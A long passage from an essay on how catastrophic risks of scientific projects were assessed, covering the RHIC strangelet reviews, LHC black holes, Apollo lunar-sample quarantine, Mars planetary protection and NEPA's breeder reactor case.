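Arthur Compton, who had approved the Chicago reactor, later described the decision to the novelist Pearl Buck, and *American Weekly* published her account in 1959. She reported that he had resolved to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculation had put it slightly lower.

Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced Compton's figure. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In Bethe's view, the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so the analysis did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities.

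Buck might have misunderstood Compton, but Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct her, even though she had in effect accused him of gambling with humanity. Kent therefore infers that Compton did give her the figure of three in a million. If so, the figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk, but it is a rough measure of how much risk Compton thought acceptable in wartime. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was not consistent, though. Inside Science quotes him as saying it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which implies that he would accept no risk.

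If Buck's account is accurate, Compton had at least set a limit on acceptable risk before the experiment, as some researchers now want AI companies to do. But the public learned of the limit only 14 years later, and according to Kent, the interview caused no controversy.

### Two hazards of the same collider

Physicists examined one possible catastrophe at RHIC before anyone had settled its design. Empty space might be only temporarily stable, and a violent enough disturbance might then tip it into a different state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 the proposal to build RHIC prompted Piet Hut and Martin Rees to ask whether a collider could trigger this. Cosmic rays, particles that cross space at nearly the speed of light, sometimes hit one another. Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already occurred in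 the part of the universe from which such a change could have reached us. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives an upper bound on the risk of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Brookhaven issued its conceptual design for the machine in May 1986, three years after this calculation, and began construction in 1991. Nobody published a similar study of strangelets in those years, although Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 had suggested that matter containing strange quarks might be stable. The 1999 committee conceded, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, that the question could have come up even before the earlier heavy-ion experiments at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

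The question of RHIC's safety came up by accident, as Johnson recounts. After *Scientific American* ran an article on RHIC in March 1999, worried readers wrote in to ask about black holes. One of them was Walter Wagner, who later sued to stop the machine. The magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. In the July issue he dismissed black holes but added that RHIC might conceivably make strangelets. He compared the fear about them to "ice-9", a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans on contact, and called a disaster "not plausible". Reporters were less sure, and before the end of July the laboratory's director had asked four physicists for a report, according to Johnson's earlier article *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The four were Wilczek, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss.

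By then beams were already circulating in the finished machine. In August 1999, Jaffe told a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the director had to take an absurd safety question seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation. He may have been right about the physics, but he had stated his conclusion weeks before the report was ready. The committee completed its work by the end of September, and RHIC produced its first collisions in June 2000. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner later pointed out that every member either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for his own theoretical work.

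### What a dangerous strangelet would have to do

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. According to the committee's report, a strangelet, a small lump of this matter, could destroy the Earth only if four conditions held:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a star.
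- Very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter, at least a ten-millionth of a second.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
- The most stable form of the lump has a negative electric charge.

A strangelet's charge matters because atomic nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and stay harmlessly in the material where it landed. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it. This would make the strangelet briefly positive, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that such a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might eventually consume the planet and leave a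 ball about 200 metres across.

The committee thought each condition unlikely and found no plausible reason to expect the third or fourth to hold. Collisions at RHIC are extremely hot, whereas strangelets are cold and loosely bound, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A negative strangelet would also need more strange quarks than a positive one of the same size, and each extra strange quark makes it harder to assemble. The committee used the rate at which small nuclei clump together in earlier experiments to estimate that one typical dangerous strangelet would appear in 10⁴⁶ collisions. Even if such a strangelet could exist, the chance of producing one over RHIC's planned life would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

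By this reasoning, strangelets were more likely to appear at lower energies, so older machines had been riskier than RHIC would be. Experiments at Brookhaven and CERN had looked for strangelets and found none. This supports the committee's theory, though there had been too few collisions to prove RHIC safe without relying on that theory. The theory also implies that physicists had already accepted most of any danger without a review.

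### The argument from the Moon

Both groups of physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its soil contains iron. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

The committee used the Moon's survival to put an upper bound on the risk. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon at RHIC's energy about 2 × 10²² times. However, a strangelet made on the Moon would keep much of the cosmic ray's speed and would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly and survive. The committee therefore counted only one lunar collision in a million, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁶. If each had a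 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ chance of producing a surviving strangelet, about one should have formed on the Moon by now. At that rate, RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would carry a total risk of 2 × 10¹¹ divided by 2 × 10¹⁶, or 1 in 100,000.

This is a weak standard of proof. Kent pointed out that if the expected number of strangelets is one, the Moon still has a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

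The result also depends on which natural collisions count as similar to those at RHIC, which was to collide gold nuclei. Gold and other very heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. If only these nuclei can produce strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy, there are too few relevant lunar collisions for the Moon's survival to set a limit on the risk. The committee considered iron nearly as good as gold for this purpose and lower energies more dangerous than higher ones, so it took the most favourable case, a bound of 2 in 100 billion, very seriously.

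### The argument from exploding stars

Dar and colleagues at CERN wanted a limit that would hold even under the worst assumptions. They supposed that strangelets appear only in collisions between very heavy nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the collision. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then move so fast that it broke up, and the lunar evidence would be useless.

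They therefore looked for natural collisions that resemble those in a collider, and found them in the rare cases when two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. A strangelet from such a collision would drift slowly until a forming star swept it up. It would then consume the star, and astronomers would see something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed a large number of extra ones. From this they derived an upper limit of 1 in 10¹⁹ on the risk from each collision at RHIC, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. If strangelets consume stars too slowly to produce a flash, the limit is a hundred times weaker.

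The table lists the bounds for a ten-year run. The last column multiplies each by six billion people.

| Method and assumption | Highest probability of catastrophe | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron nuclei, at the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei, at that lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
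| Moon: very heavy nuclei, at RHIC's energy | No limit | No limit |
| Stars: rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Stars: slow destruction | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Dar and colleagues showed which assumptions would invalidate the committee's lunar limits. The committee replied in its revised paper that their stellar limit "evaporates" if a strangelet survives for longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decays before a star can form around it. Such a strangelet could destroy the Earth if RHIC produced it, but those produced in space would leave no trace. The committee thought both scenarios contrived, but admitted that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes, but added that none of them affected the theoretical case for safety.

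### "A comfortable margin of error"

The lunar bounds in the first version of the committee's report were ten times weaker. The most pessimistic allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, and the committee wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson compares this with the practice of American regulators, who may act when a food additive or pollutant carries a one in a million chance of killing a single person.

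Kent thought the committee must have been confused, and in 2015 he suggested that it may have mistaken its confidence in ruling out a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC for confidence in ruling out an improbable one. If a catastrophe were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be unimaginably small. The Moon's existence therefore rules out that case with overwhelming confidence. But if the probability of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon's chance of survival would be 37%.

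The CERN group also made a mistake when it concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". It had put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million each year, and at that upper limit the collider would probably destroy the Earth during such a run.

After Kent wrote to the committee, it refined its calculations, which made the bounds ten times tighter, and withdrew the phrase. It no longer judged whether any of the figures was small enough. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. But operations had been approved in August 1999, before the report, so it could have influenced only later decisions, such as the decision to go ahead with collisions. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation based on the revised paper, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

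Martin Rees, who had studied the vacuum question in 1983, wrote that the theorists of 1999 seemed to have aimed to reassure the public rather than analyse the risk objectively. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson called the concern fair but thought the two papers had answered it decisively.

### How small is small enough

Kent objected to the use of the bounds. The CERN group's main bound allows 120 expected deaths, which would not reassure anyone who had no other reason to think RHIC safe. The committee's most pessimistic revised bound allows 60,000.

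To find a stricter standard, Kent turned to the British rules for nuclear waste sites, which set a target risk of one in a million a year. An accident covered by those rules might kill about five people, so the target allows about 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. If society is to treat an accident that would kill six billion people at least as strictly, the yearly risk must be below 5 × 10⁻⁶ divided by six billion, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵. Counting future generations would lower the limit to about 10⁻²². The CERN group's main bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

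Kent proposed that, well in advance of an experiment, experts with no stake in it should help set limits on its risk and study whether it can meet them. Physicists could have followed most of this advice for RHIC. They didn't need the machine to make the lunar argument, and the committee took much of its data on heavy cosmic rays from papers published in 1989 and 1993. An early study could also have compared designs. The committee noted that replacing gold with iron would make the stellar argument ten billion times stronger, because iron is much more common in space. For a collider that used iron, the CERN group's bound would therefore have been about 2 in 10¹⁸ over ten years, well within Kent's looser limit. The loophole of the short-lived strangelet would have remained, and iron would have been less useful to the physicists, who wanted to heat as large a volume as possible. But in the 1980s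 they could still have weighed that drawback, or planned to begin with iron and move on to gold once they had learned more.

Kent considered several objections to his limit, the most obvious being that it ignores the benefits of the research. He accepted that benefits might justify a risk, but they cannot make it negligible. RHIC's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible. If they had argued instead that the knowledge was worth a small chance of disaster, the public could have debated whether it was.

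Some of Kent's colleagues thought that counting lives was the wrong approach. They argued that people willingly shorten their own lives for pleasure, so perhaps humanity should also accept small risks for a richer existence. Kent found this arguable, but replied that public policy counts lives because people agree on their value more than on anything else. His reply is strongest when the people at risk have had no say, as was true of the world's population and RHIC.

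Others compared the risk with natural ones. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of an asteroid exterminating humanity. An asteroid ten kilometres wide, which might well do so, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. To be cautious, Kent put the risk of extinction at about 1 in a billion a year. The CERN group's main bound would narrowly fail this test, and the committee's most pessimistic bound would fail by a factor of a thousand. Kent did not find the test reasonable, though he knew many thoughtful people who did. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone now alive will die within about 120 years anyway, so that so few extra deaths make little difference. People can also act to reduce the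 risk from asteroids, so it is not a fixed standard.

Kent did not expect everyone to settle on one number, which is a practical weakness in a proposal to agree on a limit in advance. But even a disputed limit would have been useful at Brookhaven, where the committee first called its own risk figures comfortable and then declined to say what level of risk would count as comfortable.

### Whether theory is enough

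The committee's main reply is that the argument about bounds is irrelevant. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* rests the case for safety on established physics and treats evidence from the Moon and the stars as additional support. A catastrophe would require several independent and robust theoretical arguments to be wrong at once. Anyone who insists on worst-case assumptions can always invent one under which the evidence fails, because no limit holds if any change to the laws of physics is allowed.

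Kent criticized the laboratory and several commentators for telling the public that the observations alone were reassuring. He took no position on whether the theory was sufficient, but granted that physicists generally found it convincing and that, if it is correct, the risk is exactly zero.

The two groups of experts also disagreed about the theory. The committee believed that theory alone could "firmly" exclude the danger. Dar and colleagues also found it very hard to imagine how RHIC could make a strangelet, but wrote that physicists could not settle the question theoretically "with the tools at our disposal", so they looked for evidence in space. An official who had to decide in 1999 could not simply defer to the specialists, because they disagreed about which argument to rely on.

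Wilczek told *Scientific American* that RHIC could not make black holes, but according to Johnson, later work in string theory undermined the assumptions he relied on. The next collider therefore needed a new safety argument, although the later work did not make RHIC dangerous.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The next collider was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which was already under construction in 1999. One of its experiments, ALICE, was to collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Dar and colleagues applied their stellar argument to it and found a much smaller margin of safety, because cosmic rays at that energy are rarer. Their limit was about 53,000 times weaker than the one for RHIC. Over ten years with a similar number of collisions, that allows a risk of about 1 in 1,000. They recommended improving the limit, and suggested that it would be far stronger if collisions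 between iron nuclei were at least as good at making strangelets. The warning came after the design but years before the machine could run, so physicists had time to follow it up.

In 2008, when the LHC was nearly ready, critics were more concerned about black holes. Some theorists had proposed that the machine might produce microscopic ones, which nearly all physicists expected to evaporate at once through a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody had yet observed this process, and others pointed out that the LHC could test Hawking's prediction. Critics then asked why CERN was relying on that prediction for safety.

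Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with a three-part analysis in 2008. They first argued that several different physical theories predict that the black holes would evaporate rapidly. If that is wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. If the black holes are neutral instead, cosmic rays should also have created them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Any black hole that could consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers can see very old ones.

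### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that affects all these reviews. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The reader needs to know the probability overall, including the chance that the argument contains a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

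P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The first term is about one in a billion, and the second is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the report's calculation hardly affects the total.

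A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The model covers biomedical papers, and physicists may make fewer mistakes. But the stellar argument for RHIC has about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall.

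The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos made such an error in 1954. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. They understood the theory, but their model of the explosion was too narrow. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. LA-602 came from the same laboratory and dealt with the same kind of physics, but it exaggerated the danger on purpose, which the designers of Castle Bravo had no reason to do.

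The safety case for RHIC also had a gap. In 2005, five years after the machine began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even in a universe where such catastrophes are common, anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has escaped so far. The gap is most serious for the decay of empty space, which nobody could survive to observe, whereas people could watch a distant star explode. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when the Earth formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in 10¹² a year. Correcting the mistake did not reveal a danger, but the repaired limit is far weaker than the 1983 bound and a thousand times looser than the standard Kent proposed.

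The hardest number to estimate is the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. A physicist can reply that it is tiny, because a flaw in the argument does not create a mechanism for destroying the Earth. Ord and colleagues thought few people would claim to know its value. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. The chance of a catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the latest safety report should not settle the question.

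This also makes Kent's limit harder to meet. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, it can establish a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ only if the probability of catastrophe is below 10⁻¹² even when the argument fails. No single calculation can show that. Several independent arguments can come closer, and Ord and colleagues praise the black hole analysis for combining three. They also recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger. These checks take time, which is easier to find before a laboratory has built the machine.

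### Changes after the review

The committee had assessed a plan for RHIC to collide gold nuclei for ten years. By 2015 the machine was in its fifteenth year. According to Johnson, Brookhaven had begun to use copper and uranium as well as gold, and had upgraded the machine to produce many times more collisions than its original design allowed. Ten times as many collisions would make each of the bounds ten times weaker.

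Johnson reports no new assessment of these changes. In 2014 he and Michael Baram publicly urged a federal commission to consider whether RHIC needed one. When questioned that year, physicists at Brookhaven pointed out that the collisions so far had caused no problem. That is some evidence against a rapid catastrophe, but not against a strangelet that grows unnoticed for years.

RHIC's planned successor at Brookhaven, the Electron-Ion Collider, will collide electrons with protons and nuclei instead of heavy nuclei with each other, so the 1999 committee's reasoning gives less cause to worry about strangelets there. Physicists can examine the committee's more general concerns, black holes and the stability of empty space, using only the proposal for a machine, as Hut and Rees did for empty space in 1983.

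## Apollo and the quarantine of lunar samples

In 1960, a year before NASA hired a company to build the Apollo capsule, the Space Science Board gave it its first warning about lunar microbes. The board, a panel of 16 scientists at the US National Academy of Sciences, thought that life could in theory exist elsewhere in the solar system, and that the cold, airless ground just below the Moon's surface would preserve microbes well. It advised NASA to set up a committee on quarantine with other government agencies. According to Meltzer's *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), a history published by NASA, the agency thanked the board but did not act on the advice.

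The board worried about *back contamination*, the arrival on Earth of organisms from another world. If such an organism could multiply here, it might be impossible to stop.

### Requirements that came after the capsule

President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961. That November NASA chose North American Aviation to build the command module, the capsule that would bring the crew home. In June 1962 the board warned that alien organisms could cause "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind". Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the danger at a budget hearing in April 1963, and NASA promised to study it but did not follow through. Biologists had little influence at the agency, and most space scientists thought the risk was extremely small.

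In early 1964 staff at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston proposed a special laboratory for Moon rocks, but its purpose was to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth. In July the board held a conference of health officials, agricultural specialists and military biologists, who recommended isolating the rocks, the spacecraft and, for at least three weeks, the astronauts. Even so, a second call for quarantine in February 1965 surprised NASA, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

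The pressure became serious that September, when NASA met the US Public Health Service. When asked, the service's officials said they would refuse to let an Apollo crew into the country if NASA handled them like the crews of the earlier Gemini flights, which had only orbited the Earth. They also wanted the capsule's interior kept sealed off from the air after it splashed down. Owen Maynard, who led systems engineering in Houston, told his staff that they were "morally obligated" to prevent contamination and could not use limits on weight, cost or schedule as an excuse.

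In January 1966 NASA set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. Its members came from NASA, the National Academy of Sciences and the federal departments responsible for health, agriculture and wildlife. NASA then asked Congress for $9.1 million to build the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. A House subcommittee first rejected the request, according to a chronology by the National Academies, but Congress eventually granted $8.1 million. George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, admitted during the hearings that the agency should have recognised the need in 1961 rather than 1964. Builders started work in July 1966 and finished the structure in September 1967.

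### A capsule that nobody could keep sealed

NASA could add a laboratory late in the programme because it was a separate building, but the capsule was much harder to change. Its designers had expected the crew to let in outside air after splashdown, and NASA calculated that a poorly ventilated cabin in tropical waters would become hot enough to kill them.

The committee first raised the problem in April 1966. It wanted a ship to lift the sealed capsule out of the water with the astronauts inside. NASA had tried this with Gemini capsules and judged it too dangerous. In eight-foot swells, the load on a ship's crane might reach 44,000 pounds, well above the Navy's safety limit of 32,000.

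The committee also suggested fitting a filter to the air vents to trap microbes. NASA found that this would cut airflow by about 83%. A fan strong enough to make up the difference would need 325 watts instead of 15 and add about 470 pounds to the spacecraft. NASA rejected the idea as impractical, despite what Maynard had told his engineers about weight. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist on the committee, proposed that swimmers attach a filter and a powered fan from outside before anyone opened the hatch. Houston objected that this could endanger the swimmers in the open sea.

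These solutions were expensive or dangerous partly because they had to fit a capsule and ships that already existed. If NASA had made a sealed return a requirement in 1961, engineers could have allowed for the extra weight and power from the start. They might still have decided a sealed return was not worth the cost.

### Who accepted the breaches

The Public Health Service believed it had the legal power to quarantine anything that might bring disease into the country, which would have let it stop Apollo. In August 1967, after more than 18 months of negotiation, the agencies on the committee agreed not to take any action affecting the lunar programme unless all of them recommended it. NASA was a member, so the agreement let it veto any such action by its regulators.

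The committee changed its mind several times about the capsule. In October 1966 it accepted that filters already inside the cabin would clean the air well enough. In February 1968 it asked again for a filter on the vents. By 1969 Vishniac had concluded that Apollo was moving "at a pace which we can not stop".

The committee's chairman, David Sencer, also headed the CDC. On 7 April 1969 he wrote to NASA's administrator that opening the capsule at sea violated the concept of biological containment. In the same letter he accepted the plan, reasoning that strict cleaning by the crew could make the risk acceptably low. Meltzer suggests that Sencer may not have wanted to be remembered as the man who made the United States miss Kennedy's deadline. The committee approved the recovery procedures on 19 May, two months before launch, but in June it was still urging NASA to look for a way to keep the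 capsule closed.

### The return of Apollo 11

The astronauts came home in six steps, and containment clearly failed at the third and fourth.

1. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin left the Moon and tried to clean their suits with a brush attached to an exhaust hose. The dust clung to everything, and the brush removed little of it.
2. Michael Collins, waiting in the command module, kept its air pressure higher than that of the lander so that air would flow away from him. On the way home the cabin air passed repeatedly through filters.
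3. On 24 July 1969 the capsule vented air as it came down, as IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* describes. Any microbes in that air would have gone straight into the atmosphere.
4. The capsule landed in the Pacific less than 13 miles from the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*. A swimmer opened the hatch, passed in three protective suits and closed it again. The astronauts put the suits on, and he opened it a second time to let them out. Swimmers wiped the vents and hatch with iodine, which could do nothing about microbes already in the air or the sea.
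5. A helicopter flew the astronauts to the ship. Their suits had filters to clean the air they breathed out, but contained seawater when the men removed them, so the suits may have leaked.
6. The astronauts entered a converted Airstream trailer on the ship. Fans kept the pressure inside lower than outside, so that any leak would draw air inwards. They stayed there until they reached the laboratory in Houston on 27 July.

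NASA had relied heavily on the second step. It estimated that five hours of filtering would remove virtually all the dust from the lander's air, assuming the dust was spread evenly through the cabin. On 19 earlier flights dirt had tended to float rather than stick to surfaces, but Moon dust stuck. On Apollo 12, four months later, the astronauts brought back so much dust that it coated every surface of the command module and hung in the air. The filters could not clear it as thoroughly as NASA had hoped.

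### Failures inside the laboratory

The laboratory had to protect the lunar rocks from contamination on Earth and contain anything alive in them. To keep the rocks clean, technicians opened the sample boxes in a vacuum chamber that imitated conditions on the Moon, reaching in through gloves fixed to its wall. The outside air pressed on the gloves at about 15 pounds per square inch, and they kept tearing.

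In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, published in the history journal *Isis*, Degroot (2023) contrasts failures like these with NASA's public assurances that its safeguards were secure. According to CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*, which reports his findings, inspectors found 82 problems in October 1968 and about 140 in December. Meltzer's figures for December are 72 mandatory changes and 91 desirable ones. NASA had considered testing the laboratory with the bacterium that causes Q fever, but dropped the idea because an escape could have sickened thousands of its employees just before the landing.

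A 30-day rehearsal in March and April 1969 went badly too. The committee found poor laboratory procedures, unexplained deaths among the test plants and animals, and what looked like a casual attitude to contamination. The autoclaves, which used steam to sterilise anything leaving the sealed area, had been filling with water. NASA then certified its own repairs, and the committee agreed to sign the certificates without inspecting the laboratory again. The last signature came less than 24 hours before the astronauts splashed down.

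On 31 July a glove burst. Air rushed into the chamber and reached most of the samples, and two technicians went into quarantine. Staff stopped using a vacuum for most of the rocks and filled the chamber with nitrogen instead. A leak in another part of the laboratory soon exposed four more technicians, bringing the number of people in quarantine to 23, according to Time's contemporary report *Space*. It counted ten contamination alarms in under three weeks, most of them false. During Apollo 12 a small cut in a glove sent 11 people into quarantine. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* reports that Degroot counted 24 exposed workers, and quotes his finding that the failures were "largely hidden from the public".

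These people went into quarantine, so the laboratory's second line of defence worked, but it depended on staff noticing each leak. The astronauts left quarantine on 10 August, slightly early and a month before the committee cleared the rocks, though doctors continued to monitor their health.

### The case for NASA's decision

Most scientists expected the Moon to be sterile because it has no air or liquid water and the Sun bombards its surface with strong ultraviolet light and particles. At a 1965 meeting, NASA geologist Elbert King used these facts to argue for looser handling of surface samples. James Goddard, then head of the CDC, replied that microbes might survive in sheltered places, and nobody present could refute him.

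NASA could also point to the real and familiar danger to the astronauts. John Stonesifer, who worked on the recovery, thought the agency did not expect back contamination, whatever it did. Meltzer adds that many staff knew the astronauts personally, whereas the possible victims of a lunar microbe were strangers.

Some invented numbers show how confident NASA needed to be. Suppose that lifting the sealed capsule had a 1 in 100 chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.03 expected deaths. Opening the hatch at sea would cause fewer expected deaths only if it added less than a 1 in 33 million chance of an epidemic that killed a million people. For an epidemic that killed all 3.6 billion people then alive, the added chance would have to be below 1 in 120 billion. Someone certain that the Moon was lifeless could accept that the chance was that low, but such certainty was harder to justify before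 anyone had examined a lunar rock. The astronauts had also volunteered for a dangerous job, while the other people an epidemic could have killed had not agreed to any risk.

*Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* takes a more favourable view of the programme, because officials took costly precautions against a hazard that nobody had shown to exist. That is a fair point in NASA's favour, since few of the physicists in the collider disputes did as much.

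### What the absence of lunar life proves

Laboratory staff exposed mice, quail, fish, shrimp, oysters, insects and 33 kinds of plant to lunar material. They found no microbes and no sign of disease, though some of the plants grew better. Samples from Apollo 12 and 14 gave the same result, and NASA ended the quarantine in April 1971. In *Apollo Experience Report*, Wooley (1972) thought the experience would be useful for missions to other planets.

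These results are strong evidence that the samples were harmless, but they don't show that the quarantine worked, because if the Moon is sterile, a leaking quarantine would have led to the same outcome as a perfect one. IFLScience quotes Degroot as writing, "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed." He thinks the microbes that seemed most likely to evolve on the Moon would probably have infected the astronauts and escaped into the ocean.

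NASA's decision has to be judged by what the agency knew at the time, not by the good outcome. NASA knew that lunar life was improbable, that its escape could be catastrophic, and that the capsule would not contain it. It had heard the first warning early enough to design for the risk, but waited until every remaining choice endangered someone.

### Mars

NASA addressed the opposite problem, carrying Earth's microbes to Mars, much earlier in the design. In 1966 COSPAR, an international committee on space research, recommended limiting the chance of contaminating a planet that might support life to 1 in 1,000. It allotted the United States 4.4 in 10,000 for all its missions combined, which NASA divided among them. Space agencies had therefore agreed on an acceptable risk of contaminating Mars while Sencer's committee was still arguing about whether to seal the Apollo capsule.

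The limit shaped the two Viking spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 1976. NASA decided to sterilise the landers with heat, so from the mid-1960s its engineers tested more than 40,000 parts to find which could survive up to 135°C. They looked for or developed better versions of those that failed. Viking's scientists also had a reason to cooperate, because a stray microbe could have ruined their search for life. On Apollo, quarantine delayed the geologists' work and used up some of their rock. The geologists wanted the biological tests to use no more than 5% of the samples, while the doctor responsible for quarantine asked for 10%.

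Samples brought back from Mars would pose the same problem as Apollo's lunar samples, but would be more likely to contain life. Live Science's *Should the Moon Be Quarantined?* explains that missions returning material from potentially habitable worlds now fall into category V, which requires protection for the Earth. Because the category depends on the destination, engineers know before they design the capsule that they must contain the samples. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) likewise planned for a quarantine facility years in advance and drew on lessons from Apollo.

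Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that a biologist who studies invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist want NASA to go further and build a containment laboratory on the Moon. According to EarthSky, scientists would hold possibly living samples there until they knew whether they were dangerous. If a glove tore, the laboratory's staff would be exposed, but Earth would not be, as long as the staff did not return too soon.

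## When US environmental law requires the assessment

Since 1 January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. An agency whose project would significantly affect the environment must write an *environmental impact statement*, which describes the likely harm and compares alternatives. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it first writes a shorter *environmental assessment* to find out. Once it has done this work properly, it may go ahead even if it expects serious harm. The Act can apply to research that an agency conducts, funds or approves, but not to purely private work.

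NEPA thus puts the precautionary ordering into law, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". In 1997, opponents of the Cassini space probe sued in Hawaii to stop its launch. NASA showed that it had studied the possible accidents and their effects on health, and the court refused to second-guess its conclusions. As Johnson points out, it made no difference to the case whether Cassini was unreasonably dangerous. Under NEPA, opponents can argue only that an agency assessed a project badly, too late or not at all.

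### The breeder reactor programme

The leading case on when to assess a research programme is *Scientists' Inst. for Pub. Info., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Com'n* (1973), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Most reactors depend on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder surrounds its core with the much more common uranium-238, and neutrons escaping from the core turn some of it into plutonium-239, which is also a fuel. Engineers expected a typical breeder to make enough plutonium in about ten years to refuel itself and a second reactor of similar size.

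The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, built experimental breeder reactors in the 1950s. By 1967 it had given priority to a design cooled by liquid sodium and was trying to create an industry as well as a technology. In June 1971 President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. The programme's budget rose from $90.3 million in fiscal year 1971 to $130 million the next year, and the Commission expected the government to spend more than $2 billion in future.

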